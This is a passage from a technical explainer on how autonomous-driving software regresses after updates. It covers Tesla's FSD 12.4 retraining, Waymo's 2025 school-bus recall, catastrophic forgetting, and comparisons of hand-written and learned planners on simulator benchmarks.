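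How much generalisation helps in a new situation probably depends on which familiar situations the new one resembles. A wrecked car in the road looks like other obstacles, and treating it like most of them, by slowing down and going round, is the right response. A left-turn lane with open road ahead looks like the many lanes that continue across the junction, but treating it like those lanes means going straight on, which is the error the hand-written rule was there to prevent. A network that generalises well may therefore handle strange events and still miss a marking that legally requires something different from what the road's appearance suggests.

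### Telling a coverage gap from a perception failure

A car may go straight on from a turning lane because its cameras missed the arrow, not because of a gap in the planner's training data. Fixing that perception failure requires better cameras or more labelled images of worn paint, whereas more clips of the right behaviour would address a training gap.

To locate a fault, engineers can start with the network's extra outputs, such as its drawing of the road. In one of the turns that Jaeger and colleagues examined, the network drew the road correctly but planned a path that cut into the oncoming lane. The information had reached the network, so the fault arose between its picture of the road and its path. An output that leaves out an arrow is less conclusive, because the network may still have used the arrow in a form the output doesn't show.

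A second method is to keep the perception and replace the planner. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) did this with UniAD, the research model with recognisable parts. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 simulated runs. In 31 of these, a hand-written planner completed the route using the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. The cause of the other 151 collisions is unresolved, because both planners can fail in a scene even if the perception is adequate.

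Neither method works well on a network that has no separate parts and few extra outputs. Engineers can instead rebuild the scene in a simulator and change one thing at a time.

| Change to the scene | If the car now turns left | If it still goes straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Repaint the worn arrow | It probably missed the arrow before | The fault probably lies after detection |
| Remove the car in front | It was following that car | It was not relying on that car alone |
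| Start the car in the centre of its lane | It had drifted into an unfamiliar position | Drift is not the main cause |

If the car goes straight on in all three versions, the engineers can next search the training data for similar clips. Finding only five would suggest that the situation is rare in the data, while 50,000 would suggest that the model learned another shortcut or that the clips themselves show wrong behaviour. The engineers can then add several hundred good examples, retrain the model, and test it at junctions that were not in those examples. If the car drives correctly there, that would be fairly strong evidence of a coverage gap.

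The two causes can also overlap. A network may miss worn arrows because its training data contain few of them, which is a gap in the perception data. In an end-to-end model, the same weights may serve both detection and planning, so there may be no clear boundary between them.

Outsiders can't run any of these tests on Tesla's cars. NHTSA could use the crash timelines it has requested to distinguish many perception failures from other failures, but telling a coverage gap from a shortcut would also require searching Tesla's training clips.

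## How a change in one part can spoil behaviour elsewhere

A driving system can also get worse without anyone deleting a rule, when a developer improves one part and disrupts another behaviour that depended on it. In a neural network, this can happen because many behaviours share the same weights. In a modular system, it can happen because one module relies on information from another. A change of the second kind led Waymo's driverless taxis to drive past stopped school buses in 2025.

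### Why training for one thing changes another

A toy model with three weights is enough to show the effect. It sets the strength of the braking from three things the camera may detect, each of which counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

braking = u · (something ahead) + v · (looks solid) + p · (shaped like a person)

At first u = 0, v = 1 and p = 0, so the car brakes only for things that look solid. It correctly brakes for a parked car and ignores a plastic bag, but it also ignores a pedestrian at night, who is too dim to register as solid. To fix this, the developer trains the model further on clips of such pedestrians, for which the loss is (u + p − 1)². Raising u lowers this loss as fast as raising p does, so training raises both until each reaches 0.5.

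| Object ahead | Correct braking | Before | After training on pedestrians only | After training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Plastic bag | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pedestrian at night | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The car now brakes for the pedestrian, but it also brakes for plastic bags and brakes too hard for parked cars. The weight u affects all three cases, and nothing in the pedestrian clips would penalise a higher value.

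Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network loses something it had learned because later training changed the weights that knowledge depended on. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They taught a small network the sums involving one (1 + 1, 1 + 2 and so on) and then the sums involving two. While the network learned the second set, it lost most of the first.

The usual remedy is to keep the old examples in the training mix. In the toy model, the values u = 0, v = 1 and p = 1 handle all three objects correctly, and training finds these values if the mix still includes the clips of cars and bags. A real driving network has far more weights, so it can usually learn the new behaviour and keep the old. But the remedy protects only behaviours that appear in the mix, and Tesla trains on a small selection of its recordings, which may leave some behaviours out.

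In Guan and Li's driving experiment, described earlier, retraining the whole network spoiled behaviour in far more scenes than it repaired, while a correction that did not change the weights spoiled it in very few.

### Patches in hand-written code

In hand-written code, an engineer could have fixed the pedestrian problem by adding one line that makes the car brake if the camera detects a person ahead. The car would treat bags and parked cars as before, because the new line never runs for them.

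Tesla's remedy for the February 2023 recall, which covered turn-only lanes, was partly a list of such local repairs. The first item in Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* concerns yellow lights. The software would now take into account the deceleration needed to stop, the time needed to enter and leave the junction, and how far across the car would be when the light turned red. An engineer can see which situations the change affects directly from such a description.

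Patches have side effects too. A patch that makes a car stop at more yellow lights also makes it wait at red ones for longer overall, so it uses the code for moving off more often. A driver close behind may not expect the car to stop. If other code uses the same estimate of stopping distance, adjusting that estimate for yellow lights may also change how the car approaches a queue.

When a patch to hand-written code causes a problem elsewhere, engineers know where to start looking. They can compare the two versions to find the few lines that differ, then search for the other parts of the code that use them. Retraining a network may change nearly every weight slightly, and engineers can tell very little from a list of those changes about which behaviours they affect.

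### FSD 12.4 and too much training on interventions

In spring 2024, Tesla was preparing version 12.4 of its self-driving software, for which it had completely retrained its models. According to the car-news site autoevolution, Musk promised five to ten times as many miles per intervention as with version 12.3. The retraining was also supposed to make the driving more comfortable.

Tesla sent a first build to testers, mostly employees, on 20 May and then withdrew it. Version 12.4.1 reached the first customers in early June. Testers complained that it hesitated, drove slower than it needed to, braked for no reason and kept changing lanes, and some thought it wasn't ready to replace version 12.3.6.

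Version 12.4.2 followed on 30 June. The next day, Musk wrote in a post reproduced by autoevolution that the release "had far fewer interventions, but suffered in driving smoothness". He partly blamed "too much training on interventions and not enough on normal driving", and compared it to a doctor who trains too much on emergency patients.

Suppose the cameras pick up an unclear shape at the kerb, and that drivers brake firmly for such a shape in 2% of ordinary clips and 60% of clips from interventions. (The numbers are invented.) If a share m of the training clips comes from interventions, the average braking in the clips is

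b = (1 − m) · 0.02 + m · 0.60

where 1 stands for firm braking. A network that can't tell the harmless shapes from the dangerous ones has the lowest squared loss if it outputs this average every time. With 1% of clips from interventions, b is about 0.03, which passengers would hardly notice. With 30%, it is 0.19, and the car brakes at about a fifth of full strength for every unclear shape. It would probably need fewer interventions, because it has already begun to slow when a shape turns out to be a child, but it would also drive less smoothly past all the shapes that are nothing.

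This is an effect of the data mix, and it doesn't require forgetting in the strict sense. Changing the proportions of clips can be enough to cause it, even if no clip is missing and the developer trains a new network from scratch.

Musk's explanation deserves some weight because he had access to Tesla's internal results and was admitting a fault. But he gave it in a few lines on social media, without figures, and said it was only part of the problem. His claim of "far fewer interventions" also served Tesla's interests. The testers' complaints fit his explanation, though the testers drove different roads and compared the versions by impression. The deletion of the hand-written city-street rules can't explain the change, since both versions came after the switch to a learned model. So version 12.4 is reasonably good evidence that retraining made a learned system worse at something Tesla was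 trying to improve.

### What former employees told Reuters

In May 2026, Reuters published an investigation based on interviews with a former self-driving engineer and nine former data labellers, who annotated video used to train Tesla's software. Two of the former employees said the software was still erratic as Tesla prepared to launch its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025. With each update, some driving behaviours improved and others got worse. Two screens in Tesla's Utah office showed the miles between interventions, and one labeller said the figure "would go up and down like the stock market", without steady improvement.

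Four former employees also said that managers often started new labelling projects after news reports or social media posts about a mistake. One project dealt with railway crossings and another with sunlight that blinds a camera. If Tesla added the resulting clips to the training data without adjusting the rest, each project would have shifted the mix a little towards the kind of situation that prompted it. However, none of the employees made that connection when speaking to Reuters.

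These accounts are the closest available to an inside view, but they come from unnamed former Tesla workers. Labellers see only the clips they are assigned, so they can recognise individual failures better than they can judge a whole release. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

The figure on the screens would also have moved by chance. If a test fleet needs 25 interventions per release on average, the count will typically vary by about 5 (20%) in either direction even if the software hasn't changed. The two employees' statement that particular behaviours got worse is therefore more informative than the comparison with the stock market, but Reuters doesn't say which behaviours or versions they meant.

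### The repair at Joppa

Tesla has also tried to fix FSD's behaviour at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where several of the red-light incidents in investigation PE25012 happened. After consulting the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, NHTSA concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". It also said it understood that Tesla had since taken action there.

The possible side effects depend on what Tesla did. If it corrected an error in the map, such as a traffic light assigned to the wrong lane, the change would affect only that intersection. A hand-written exception for those coordinates would be almost as contained, though it would go out of date if the state moved the lights. If Tesla added clips from Joppa to its training data, it changed weights that the cars use at every intersection in the country, so it would have to check other intersections for new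 mistakes.

NHTSA doesn't say which of these Tesla chose or whether the action worked. Its evidence for the repeated incidents is fairly strong because it worked with the local authorities. Its information about Tesla's action probably came from Tesla, and the word "understands" suggests that NHTSA had not checked that information.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

The best-documented regression of this kind comes from Waymo. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals are off. On an undivided road, this applies to traffic in both directions. From September 2025, some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

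Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features that kept the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. In the release of 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with the August release.

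In code, the fault might have looked like this (the lines and numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published its own):

```
if bus.chance_of_moving > 0.5 and my_car.is_in_its_way:
    drive_on()
elif bus.stop_arm_is_out:
    stay_stopped()
```

The two conditions are in the wrong order, because the car should always check the stop arm first. But if the old prediction method gives a loading bus a 10% chance of moving, the first condition is never true beside one, and the car stays put. If the new method gives the same bus a 60% chance, the first condition becomes true and the car drives on. Neither condition has changed, so an engineer who reviewed only the changed prediction code would not have seen them.

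Waymo's fix is consistent with this explanation. The company changed the software so that making way for another vehicle no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. It did not say that it had gone back to the old prediction method.

Waymo gave NHTSA these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment of that release |
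| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and continues before the stop arm is in |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in illegal passes and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix across the fleet in stages |
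| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The recall covers all 3,067 driverless-capable cars that had the affected software, though far fewer of them passed a bus. Waymo owns all the cars and had already updated them when it filed the recall, so the filing was a formal record of a completed repair. Waymo reported no collisions.

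Regulators began their own inquiry during the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the rollout. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A Waymo car had come out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and then driven round the front of the bus and along its other side while students were getting off. This may be the first case on Waymo's list, which has the same date but a different description.

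On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo decided to file one.

### Which incidents the change explains

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, lists 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, more than Waymo's 12 citations. The district's buses carry cameras, and the videos date from 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

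So at least seven of the Austin passes are not among the 12 citations, which come from the whole fleet. Some may have happened before the August release was widely in use, and others may have had a different cause. Education Week (2026) reports nine passes in Atlanta since May 2025, three months before the release. Waymo wrote that its engineers had investigated "increased rates" of illegal passes, which implies that some had happened before the increase.

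The old version was therefore not perfect around school buses. Waymo's account is still much stronger evidence of a regression than anything Tesla has published about turn-only lanes. Waymo identifies the release, says what changed in it and states that the earlier software did not fail in this way. It had access to the logs of both versions and did not benefit from the admission. It hasn't published the failure rate per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the release.

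Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, doubts that the explanation is complete. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. A reversed decision to yield can't account for a car that never yielded. According to Waymo's report, the November update also contained other improvements to behaviour around stopped school buses. This supports Koopman's view, since Waymo evidently knew of more than one thing to improve.

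### Passes after the fix

The district complained that five of the 19 passes came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to say that updates were in place. This is weak evidence against the hotfix, because the rollout continued until 17 November and the last of the 19 passes was on 14 November, so the cars involved may not yet have had the new software. The timing does suggest that Waymo reassured the district too soon.

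Later passes are harder to excuse. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. By late January 2026, the district had counted 23 passes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation on 23 January.

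At least one of the later passes had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that in Austin on the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise it. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

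In this case, the NTSB does not describe the car trying to get out of the bus's way. The software had stopped the car and a person gave the wrong answer, but the design let that one answer override flashing lights and two stop arms. NHTSA had already asked about this on 3 December in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which begins with the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus.

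In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents.

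In the public figures from Austin, 19 of the 23 school bus passes known by late January happened before the software fix had finished rolling out, whereas NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the fix. NHTSA's majority probably comes from later incidents, other cities or Waymo's own reports. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't check. People may also have reported a larger share of passes after November because the problem was getting more attention.

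If most incidents came after the hotfix, it may have failed, or it may have removed one cause while others remained. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer. According to Bot Mutiny, the NTSB was still investigating in November.

Waymo also believes that the November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, with roughly 1% of human drivers. His comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a robotaxi is on the road all day and meets far more buses than a private car does. The relevant figure is violations per encounter, which NHTSA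 may be able to calculate because it asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

### Whether a learned model was involved

Waymo did not say in its recall report which parts of the software were learned. The prediction method probably was, since Waymo's current system consists largely of learned modules. The features for making way could have been hand-written, learned or a mixture of both.

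Koopman speculates that the problem came from a large shift to end-to-end machine learning, which he expects to improve ordinary driving but make unusual cases harder to fix. He gives no evidence from inside Waymo, and the recall report neither confirms nor rules out his explanation. NHTSA has asked for details of every relevant design change since March 2020, including the reason for it and the versions before and after. The answer would probably show whether he is right.

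His other argument, which doesn't depend on how the software works, is that only miles driven on the August release count as evidence about a behaviour that appeared only with that release. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, but on earlier versions. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gives for the fleet, the cars drove roughly 14 million miles between the release's broad deployment in mid-September and the start of the hotfix.

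### When a rule stays and its inputs change

When the school-bus fault occurred, Waymo's priority features were still in the software and worked as designed, but their inputs had changed. A developer can keep a rule and still change how the car behaves, because its behaviour also depends on everything that feeds into the rule. This would be true even if the priority features were entirely hand-written.

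D. Sculley and colleagues at Google describe the general principle as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). In a system with learned parts, a change to one input, to the selection of training data or to a setting can alter results throughout the system. They argue that much of the technical debt in these systems lies in dependencies that nobody has written down. Technical debt is the future work developers create when they build software in a way that is quick now but hard to maintain.

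Improving one part of the system can make the car behave worse if another part was tuned to compensate for the first part's errors. Suppose a prediction program estimates the probability that a bus is about to move at half its true value, so it outputs 30% when buses move off 60% of the time. An engineer wants the car to make way whenever the bus is more likely than not to move, and finds by trial and error that a threshold of 25% works. Another team then corrects the program. Its predictions are now accurate, but the car makes way when the true probability is only 25%.

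Sculley and colleagues also warn about undeclared consumers, which are programs that use another program's output without its developers knowing. If the prediction team doesn't know that the code for making way relies on its estimates, it has no reason to test that code after a change. The paper describes one safeguard, keeping a frozen copy of the old output for dependent programs until someone has tested them with the new one. This takes extra work, and the frozen copy gradually becomes outdated.

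NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter motorway construction zones at speed. On 18 May, seven of them drove between the cones of a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The affected software goes back to March 2022 and Waymo does not link the fault to a particular update, so this isn't evidence of a regression. However, the remedy raises the priority of construction zones over other hazards, which could cause a regression if the cars became worse at avoiding those hazards.

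The rule for worn arrows at the turn-only lane could also fail because its inputs change. Under this rule, the car uses the map's arrow when the camera reports the painted one as unreadable. A developer might keep the rule but install a better perception network that always returns its best guess and never reports "unreadable". The new network reads more arrows correctly than the old one did, but the rule never runs again. Where the paint has worn away, the network guesses that the lane goes straight on, and the car drives straight ahead from a turn-only lane.

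## Experiments that compare rule-based and learned planners

When a developer switches to an end-to-end model, perception and planning change together, so either could cause a difference in the driving. The planner swap by Look in November 2026, mentioned earlier, separated the two by keeping the perception of the research model UniAD and replacing only its planner. This is the closest published test of replacing one kind of planner with the other, although hand-written planners replaced a learned one.

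### The planner swap

UniAD's perception produces a map of where the car can drive and a list of detected objects with forecasts of their movement. Look gave these outputs to sixteen hand-written planners, along with the car's speed and a command to go left, right or straight on. Each planner returned six points for the car to reach over the next three seconds, the same format that UniAD's own planner uses. The same controller then steered the car. None of the sixteen had a detailed road map.

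The sixteen planners are textbook methods that combine four ways of finding a path with four ways of turning it into a timed movement. The simplest path follows the middle of the predicted road and ignores obstacles. Hybrid A*, a better method, searches for a low-penalty route round obstacles using only curves that a car can drive. For the timing, one method tries a range of speeds along a fixed path. Another, trajectory optimisation, adjusts the steering and acceleration over three seconds to find a low-penalty movement that avoids every object's forecast position at each moment.

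The test drives took place in a simulator, HUGSIM. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, describe how it rebuilds streets from recordings of real drives, so that it can draw what the cameras would see from wherever the car goes. It then adds other cars, which may stand still, approach or steer at the test car. There are 436 scenarios, and a run ends at the first collision. The score for a run is

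HD-Score = R · (1/T) · Σ NC_t · DAC_t · (5·TTC_t + 2·C_t) / 7

R is the share of the route completed, and T is the number of moments scored. At each moment, NC is 0 if there is a collision, and DAC is 0 if the car is off the road. TTC measures whether the time to collision is safe, and C measures comfort. A car that completes half its route comfortably, without colliding or leaving the road, and keeps a safe time to collision 80% of the time scores 0.5 × (5 × 0.8 + 2)/7, or about 43 out of 100.

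Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's learned planner and seven scored lower. The best, hybrid A* with trajectory optimisation, raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. Look had adjusted the planners' settings on other data and did not change them for HUGSIM.

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
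| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Driving in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. The textbook planner usually treats a stationary car as an obstacle, so its search finds a way around. It doesn't have this advantage when a car swerves toward it, because UniAD's forecasts don't predict the swerve. In some of those scenarios, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived, while the textbook planner was still in the way.

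Slower driving doesn't explain the whole improvement. The gain was largest, at 14.6 points, in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed during the first four seconds. Where the textbook planner was much slower, the gain was only 4.0 points.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route. These are the 31 runs mentioned earlier, not the 31 standing-car collisions. They would be negative flips, about 7% of all scenarios, if the textbook planner had been the old version and UniAD's the new one. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner avoided hitting a car but failed to finish for some other reason.

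An earlier test also suggested that the planner caused some crashes. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) found that UniAD and a similar model, VAD, failed badly in simulated emergencies even though they perceived the scene accurately. According to Look, a simple braking rule that used UniAD's detections scored higher on the same test than UniAD's planner. The rule keeps the speed constant and brakes if an object in the car's path is less than two seconds away.

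### What the swap leaves open

Look tested one end-to-end model, and newer ones can plan better. On the same scenarios, the learned model WA-JEPA scores 44.9, higher than any of the textbook planners. Look lists the model from *TerraTransfer++* (2026) at 54.7, but its developers scored the path the car drove, whereas HUGSIM's own score is based mostly on the planned points. A newer model isn't always better, though. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) reports 30.1, an average weighted by the number of scenarios at each level of difficulty. Weighting Look's results the same way gives about 31 for UniAD's planner and 41 for the best textbook planner.

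HUGSIM's score also omits much of what matters at a turn-only lane. It has no term for lane arrows, stop signs or the direction of traffic, so a planner can use the oncoming lane to pass a stopped car without losing points for being in that lane. In turns, the textbook planner left the route more often than UniAD's planner did, because the road layout UniAD detected often lacked the branch the car needed to take. A production system with a map could have supplied the missing branch.

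Most importantly, the textbook planners are general methods and lack the special cases that a company adds after years of failures on the road. The experiment therefore can't measure what a driving system loses when a developer deletes those cases.

### PDM-Closed and nuPlan

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) showed that, surprisingly, a simple hand-written planner could beat learned ones. It compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The simulator gives every planner the true positions of all road users and an accurate map, so the comparison doesn't test perception.

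Their planner, PDM-Closed, builds on the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old for following the car in front:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* the safety margin. With δ = 4, a car travelling at half its target speed with a gap of twice the safety margin accelerates at about 69% of the maximum. PDM-Closed applies the formula with five target speeds and three positions across the lane, for 15 candidate movements. It simulates each for four seconds, assuming all other road users keep the same speed and direction. Then it picks the movement with the highest score, or brakes hard if that movement would lead to a collision within two seconds.

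PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 on Val14, a set of 1,118 ordinary scenarios, with traffic that reacts to the car. The formula alone scored 77, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72. PDM-Closed had an advantage because it scores candidates in much the same way as the benchmark does. But one of Look's textbook planners, which doesn't copy the benchmark, still scored 90.

### Why a good match with recordings can mean bad driving

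Dauner and colleagues also scored the planners by comparing each planned path with the one the recorded human driver took over the next eight seconds, and the ranking changed completely.

| Planner | Score against recordings | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| Driver model alone | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with learned corrections) | 84 | 92 |

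One reason is that a recording contains only one of the acceptable ways to drive. In an example from the paper, the driver model chose a different lane from the human driver but stayed safely on the road, so it scored low against the recording and high in the closed-loop test. Another reason is that a comparison with recordings puts the car back on the human driver's path before every prediction, which hides drift. In the same example, PDM-Open followed the right lane but drifted off the road once it controlled the car.

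The two tests also depend on different parts of the plan. The simulated car follows only the first two seconds of each plan before it receives a new one. PDM-Hybrid keeps PDM-Closed's path for those two seconds and uses a network to alter the rest. This doubles the score against recordings, from 42 to 84, without changing how the car drives. When the network could also alter the first two seconds, the score against recordings rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58.

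A developer who approves a learned planner because it predicts recorded driving well could therefore miss a regression. Closed-loop scores can also mislead. On Val14, replaying the human driver's recorded path among reacting traffic scores only 80, so a planner can score "better than human" partly because the recorded path can't respond when other cars behave differently. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) warns that scores near or above the human level can hide rare, dangerous failures.

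### Rare situations and the current standings

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so its near-perfect score on nuPlan mainly shows how easy nuPlan is. That is why Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan, the test with crashed cars and construction sites on which PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42. Thirty of interPlan's 80 scenarios require a lane change. PDM-Closed had no collisions in these and scored 62, but it never reached the lane it needed. A version of the driver model with an explicit lane-change rule reached the lane in 52% of them, more often than any of the learned planners, but had collisions in 20%.

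More recent results come from Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, and Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*.

| Planner | Type | Val14, reacting traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 | 42 |
| RAD | Mostly hand-written | 92 | 72 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85 | 37 |
| LAD | Learned, with a language model | 78 | 40 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned, without human recordings | 94 | not given |
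| Mosaic | Combined | 94 | 54 |
| RAD-LAD | Combined | 92 | 74 |

RAD extends PDM-Closed so that it can change lanes, search for new paths at every step, and relax some traffic rules when the road is blocked. It also uses a library of paths from recorded drives. These additions raised the interPlan score by 30 points, which means that many of the "hard" scenes required only an ability that the old planner lacked. But RAD's designers knew which abilities were missing, and the next unusual scene may require another one.

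The learned planners that imitate recordings still do worse than hand-written ones on both tests. Scaling up doesn't seem to fix this. *SAH-Drive* (2025) reports that the planner STR2, with more parameters and training data, led on Val14 but barely beat PDM-Closed on interPlan. GIGAFLOW, which learned by trial and error in a simulator among copies of itself, does much better than the imitation-based planners on Val14, so the weakness may lie more in imitation than in learning itself.

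The ranking is similar at roadworks. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from dashcam videos recorded in 17 American cities. Three learned planners scored 18 to 33, PDM-Closed scored 53, and a learned planner with a hand-written safety mechanism scored 57.5. The learned planners had trained on ordinary nuPlan driving.

These results don't carry over directly to a company's cars. Tesla has far more data and trains its network by reinforcement as well as imitation. Planners in nuPlan also get perfect perception, which removes one of the main problems that end-to-end models are supposed to solve.

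### Failures that only one planner makes

Average scores don't show how differently the planners fail. Le Large and colleagues compared PDM-Closed with FlowDrive*, a version of FlowDrive that adds some hand-written processing after the network. Each interPlan situation below has ten scenarios.

| Situation | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive* |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 54 | 78 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 9 | 27 |
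| Lane change in light traffic | 62 | 68 |
| Lane change in medium traffic | 61 | 41 |
| Lane change in dense traffic | 62 | 39 |
| All eight situations | 43 | 44 |

A developer who replaced PDM-Closed with FlowDrive* would see the average score rise slightly while the score for lane changes in dense traffic fell by 23 points. An average can hide a regression in this way, although with ten scenarios per row, a few collisions are enough to produce this pattern. PDM-Closed also gets its points in the lane-change rows by staying safely in the wrong lane.

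Look's results show a similar contrast. In HUGSIM's easy scenarios, which have no inserted car, the learned model DrivoR scored 78 and the best textbook planner scored 71. In the medium scenarios, DrivoR scored 29 and the best textbook planner scored 48. Yet DrivoR does very well on recorded scenes. *PlanWAM* (2026) implies that it scored 93.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that judges a plan without letting the plan change the scene.

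The two kinds of planner don't fail independently, however. Le Large and colleagues checked both planners' proposals at 166,806 moments on Val14 and rejected any predicted to cause a collision soon. They rejected PDM-Closed's plan 0.45% of the time, FlowDrive*'s 0.37% of the time, and both at once 0.12% of the time, or at 197 moments. If the failures were independent, both plans would have failed together at only about three moments. Some scenes are evidently hard for any planner, and the check used the same simple forecast of other cars' movements for both. Still, PDM-Closed's plan passed at about two thirds of the moments when FlowDrive*'s failed.

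Mosaic combines a rule-based planner and a learned one, and is designed to pick the better proposal at each moment. It scored 30 in the scenarios with crashed cars, where each planner alone scored zero. But in four of Val14's fourteen types of situation, it did slightly worse than the better of the two planners because it sometimes switched to the weaker plan.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment compares one production system before and after its developer deleted the special cases. To measure the effect of the deletion, a developer would need to run three versions of the system through the same corner cases in a closed-loop test.

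| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Old version against learned version | Regressions and repairs |
| Old version against the old version without its special cases | What the special cases contributed |
| Old version without its special cases against learned version | Whether learning beats general hand-written code |

The Look and nuPlan experiments come closest to the comparison in the last row. If special cases help in the situations they were written for, a production system's old code would do better in those situations than the general planners in these experiments, and deleting it would make performance drop more.

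The choice of test cases could decide the result. Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, consists of those in which PDM-Closed did badly, which puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage. A test made only from the old special cases would favour the old code, because engineers had already repaired it for those situations. The developer would also need a random sample of ordinary driving and some rare situations that neither version's engineers had worked on, all chosen before anyone saw the results.

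## Finding a regression before and after release

Tesla's fixed-route tests in Europe show how an average can hide a regression. The car passed 99.03% of 233,021 tests, of which only 2,707 involved stop signs. If a new version failed twice as many stop-sign tests (382 instead of 191), the overall pass rate would fall to 98.95%. If it also failed 191 fewer traffic-light tests, the pass rate wouldn't change. To find a regression, a developer has to count failures separately for each kind of situation, first in tests and then on the road.

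### Replaying past failures

A developer can keep a library of situations where the software once failed and test every new version on all of them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for products built on language models. Its "frozen regression suite" of core tasks and past failures runs automatically whenever the model changes. Engineers compare the results with the old version's, then accept the update or return to the old version.

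*Alteron* (2026) describes a similar tool for programs that classify text. Across three updates, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one, caused the most regressions, even though it can leave the overall score unharmed. A car developer who uses distillation to fit a network into an older in-car computer risks the same kind of regression.

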